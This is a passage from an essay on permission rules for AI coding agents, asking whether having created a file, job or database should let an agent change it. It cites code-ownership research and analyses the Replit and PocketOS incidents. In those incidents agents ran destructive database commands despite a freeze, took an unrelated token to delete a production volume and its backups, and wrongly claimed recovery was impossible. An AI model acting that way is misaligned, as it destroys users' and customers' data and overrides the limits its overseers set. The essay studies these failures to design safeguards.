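| Yes | No | Yes | Empty a trial database that the user asked for | Ask | **Allow** |
| Yes | No | No | Overwrite the untracked rates.csv to refresh the exchange rates | Ask | Ask |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete the scratch script that reproduced the bug | Leave | **Allow** |
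| No | Yes | No | Reformat the login page | Leave | Leave |
| No | No | Yes | Cancel a test job that the agent started | Leave | **Allow** |
| No | No | No | Cancel a colleague's job | Leave | Leave |

Authorship changes three of the eight verdicts, each time making the policy more permissive. It adds no protection for other people's work, because the rest of the policy already covers that. The critic is therefore right about the rule's original purpose, which was to prohibit changes. After the narrowing, only the permission it contains has any effect. Likewise, in the formula W ⊆ F ∪ N, adding the fresh state N can only enlarge what the agent may change.

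Authorship is hard to leave out if the critic wants the same three verdicts. The critic might let agents make any change that is easy to undo, even if the request doesn't cover it. That permits deleting the scratch script, but it also permits reformatting the login page, and the agent still can't cancel its own test job. The critic might instead say that every request implicitly covers clearing up the agent's own leftovers. This gives the right verdicts, but somebody still has to keep track of what the agent created.

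In principle, authorship seems to matter only as a proxy for whether anyone would miss the thing. A program that could check this directly could delete a scratch script without checking who wrote it. But checking a log to see who created a file is usually much easier than establishing that nobody relies on it.

### Permission to clean up

An agent that starts ten test jobs while looking for a bug should be allowed to stop them afterwards. Otherwise, it has to ask about each one or leave them running, which costs money and may occupy machines that colleagues need.

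The permission also makes it easier for a team to keep a strict approval rule. If the team requires approval for every irreversible command, many of the prompts will concern things the agent made minutes earlier. Exempting the agent's own recent creations removes some of those prompts without exposing anyone else's work.

Several of Claude Code's default blocks include such an exemption. Besides the rules on jobs and stateful resources, Anthropic's documentation lists a block on connecting to or scanning neighbouring containers and virtual machines that Claude didn't start. An agent that starts two containers to test how they communicate can still connect them. Without the exemption, the block would prevent this ordinary test. A footprint written beforehand could hardly have listed the containers, because they didn't exist yet.

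### Which job is "my job"?

Authorship can also help an agent work out what a request refers to. In the "cancel my job" incident, an agent picked a job by its name. Anthropic classifies this as "agent-inferred parameters" because the user supplied the operation and the agent supplied the target.

The request plainly covers cancelling one job, but the agent still has to find out which one, and it can't do that from the footprint alone. Checking reversibility doesn't help either, since cancelling any of the candidates might lose hours of work.

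The word "my" refers to ownership, so a record of ownership is the obvious place to look. Cluster software normally stores the account that submitted each job. Suppose a user says "cancel my invoice job" while three jobs are running:

| Job | Account | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| invoice-batch | The user's | The user, yesterday |
| invoice-batch-2 | A colleague's | The colleague, this morning |
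| invoice-test | The user's | The agent, an hour ago |

An agent that compares names could easily pick the colleague's job. Checking which account each job runs under rules that one out. The other two both run under the user's account, but a log of the agent's own jobs can tell them apart. If the user has just been discussing the test, they probably mean invoice-test. Otherwise, the agent can ask which of the two they mean.

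The literal rule would have stopped the agent from cancelling invoice-batch, even though the job belonged to the user who asked. To interpret "my job", the agent needs to know what the user started as well as what it started itself.

Knowing who owns a job also isn't enough to settle every such request. Anthropic gives two reasons for blocking the agent's command: the job might have belonged to someone else, and it might not have been the one the user meant. Checking the account rules out other people's jobs, but the user may have several running, so the agent could still pick the wrong one.

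### A sign that somebody else may care

If an agent finds a branch it didn't create, somebody else made it, presumably for a reason. A correct footprint would already protect the branch. But agents usually have to guess the footprint, so when an agent didn't create something, it has a reason to check again before doing anything irreversible to it.

There is some research on a related question, which is whether code has more faults when many people with little experience of it have changed it. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. They measured a developer's ownership of a component as

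changes by that developer ÷ all changes to the component.

A developer who made less than about 5% of the changes to a file counts as a minor contributor. For example, if a colleague made 70 of the 100 changes to invoice.py, the user made 27 and an agent made 3, the colleague's ownership is 70% and the agent is the only minor contributor.

In both versions of Windows, ownership was related to faults found before release and failures afterwards. Components with more minor contributors tended to have more faults. A model that predicted faults from people's contributions became much worse when the researchers removed the minor contributors' changes from the data.

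The relationship is less consistent elsewhere. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier report by the same team, found a relationship of varying strength in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) repeated the study on seven Java projects and found a significant correlation in fewer than half of them, even with the most favourable way of measuring.

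Size is part of the explanation, because more people have a reason to edit a large package and it has more room for faults. In Log4J, one of the seven projects, a package's faults had a correlation of 0.59 with its number of minor contributors and 0.90 with its size. After Foucault and colleagues adjusted for size, the correlation with minor contributors fell to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. In Eclipse JDT, the same adjustment reduced that correlation from 0.77 to 0.47, so size didn't account for all of it there.

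Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (*Code Ownership and Software Quality*, 2015) returned to Microsoft and confirmed the relationship between weak ownership and bugs in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They also tried to predict which files contained bugs from ownership alone. About 74% of the files their models flagged did contain a bug, but the models found only 38% of the files with bugs. The researchers warn that these correlations don't show that weak ownership causes bugs.

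*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, a healthcare software company. It found no strong link between minor contributors and bugs, but it did find a significant correlation between bugs and the number of major contributors. *Governing the Commons* (2024) describes a later study by Foucault and others that found a relationship in open-source projects, but one that mattered little compared with code size and the number of recent changes.

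Researchers also don't agree on who counts as an owner. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in a paper also called *Code Ownership*, compared ownership by share of commits with ownership by share of current lines, across 25 releases of seven open-source systems. The two measures typically had 0% to 40% of a file's contributors in common, depending on the system. The difference would be large for agents, which can rewrite a lot at once. If other people have made 40 commits to a 200-line file and an agent then replaces 190 of the lines in one commit, the agent owns 95% of the file by lines but about 2% by commits.

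A record of who has worked on some code probably helps a little in predicting risk, even when the code's size is known, but that is weak support for a protective rule. An agent new to a repository is a minor contributor to almost every file in it, so the record can't help it identify which files need the most care. The studies also concern faults that people introduced by editing code, which is a different harm from deleting a colleague's branch. If anything, they favour having the main contributor review an agent's edit, as teams already arrange with code-owner files, rather than forbidding it.

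### Where authorship misleads

An agent can correctly remember making something and still have no business changing it. The clearest example is a commit that the agent has pushed to a shared server:

1. The agent commits the invoice fix, and Git gives the commit an identifier, say a1f. The agent pushes it.
2. A colleague fetches a1f and builds on it.
3. The agent notices a mistake and amends the commit. Git can't alter a stored commit, so it creates a replacement, b2c.
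4. The server rejects an ordinary push of b2c, because accepting it would drop a1f from the branch. If the agent forces the push, the colleague's work now rests on a commit that is no longer in the shared history, and the colleague has to sort out the difference.

The agent created a1f a few minutes earlier, so a rule based only on authorship would let it do all this. Claude Code blocks an amendment if the latest commit doesn't come from the current session. According to Anthropic, it has also blocked amendments to pushed commits since version 2.1.198, even if Claude made them. The first condition concerns authorship, and the second concerns whether others may already rely on the commit.

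Claude may still reword the message of a commit it made in the session, as long as it adds no other changes. Rewording also replaces the commit, but this does no harm while the new commit stays on the user's machine, and Claude Code separately blocks the force push that would send it to everyone else. If Claude needs to correct the code itself, it can add a second commit.

Other people's data can end up in a database an agent created without the agent noticing. Suppose an agent sets up a database in the morning to test a sign-up form. The user likes the form and sends the link to some customers, and by the afternoon forty of them have registered. The log correctly records that the agent created the database, but the agent did not create the registrations. Before deleting a database it created, an agent should therefore check whether anyone else has added data since. A log could support this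 check by storing the number of rows after each of the agent's writes, although the count would not change if someone edited an existing row.

The authorship rule can also protect files that nobody wants. In the tidying test by Qu and colleagues, the agent had created none of the five files, so the literal rule would have preserved all of them, including the two that were trash. Given a terse version of the request, Claude Code deleted all five. Authorship couldn't have helped it choose, because the agent had created neither the trash nor the credentials. It would have had to look inside .env.old or ask.

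### The Replit deletion

The Replit incident of July 2025 raises the question of when a database stops being the agent's own. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the app used a single database for both development and live data, and Lemkin hadn't realised this.

He had declared what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then noticed that some database queries were returning nothing and ran a destructive command. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's later message admitting it ran `npm run db:push` without permission. The database had held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

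The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he later got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database.

The accounts leave open who created the database. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, Lemkin built the whole app on Replit, with Replit's database and the agent's help. The agent may well have set up the database at the start, in which case a rule based on authorship could have let the agent delete it. Limiting "created" to the current session makes this less likely, but it would not have helped if the agent's nine days of work counted as one session. An explicit freeze should therefore override the permission to change fresh state.

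### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted its production database. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the following sequence:

1. An agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
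2. It found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage.
4. The agent sent one request with the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data and its backups, without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds.

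When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Language models' explanations of their own past behaviour are not very reliable, but this one fits the rest of the account.

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab confirms on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Even a temporary loss can do a lot of damage if recovery takes days.

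The table shows how four rules apply to the two deletions. The footprint rule forbids changes that the task doesn't cover, and the reversibility rule forbids changes that nobody can undo.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Literal rule | Forbids it, unless the nine days count as one session and the agent set up the database | Forbids it |
| Footprint rule | Forbids it, because of the freeze | Forbids it, because nobody had asked for a deletion |
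| Reversibility rule | Allows it, because a rollback was available | Forbids it, because the request took effect at once and offered no undo |
| Narrowed rule | Forbids it, with the same exception as the literal rule | Forbids it |
| Had somebody already told the agent not to? | Yes, repeatedly | Partly |

The agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly asked. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so someone reading the instruction literally could say it didn't apply. But its purpose clearly covered the deletion, which Crane regards as a violation of both Cursor's rules and his own project's.

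The footprint rule's result for PocketOS also depends on the agent identifying its footprint correctly. An agent that took its footprint to be "everything in staging" and believed the volume belonged to staging could have concluded that the deletion was allowed. The agent was wrong about what the volume contained, but a log would have shown that it hadn't created the volume. This is the best argument for treating authorship as a warning, because an authorship check can be right when the agent's guess about the footprint is wrong.

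None of the four rules covers the agent's use of the token, since reading a token changes nothing. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. Claude Code's classifier is meant to block this, because somebody may have issued those tokens for a different task. So who issued a credential, and for what purpose, can matter more than who created the database it unlocks.

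In both incidents, most of the rules would have forbidden the deletion, and the agents already had instructions to the same effect, so better wording would probably not have saved either database. Crane draws the same conclusion and argues that the limits have to be in the access tokens and the systems that carry out deletions. He complains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

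The vendors responded by changing what an agent can do. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases, with the agent's sessions connected to the development one. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay before deletions requested by a program become final. Deletions made through its website already had this delay. With the delay, a rule that forbids only irreversible changes would permit the PocketOS deletion, even though the rental firms would still lose access to their bookings until somebody noticed and reversed it.

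Railway could not have told from the request whether the agent had created the volume. The program running the agent could have compared the ID in the command with its log and blocked the deletion, without working out whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A ban on deleting any volume would also have saved the database, but unlike the log check, it would stop the agent from removing a test volume it had created that afternoon.
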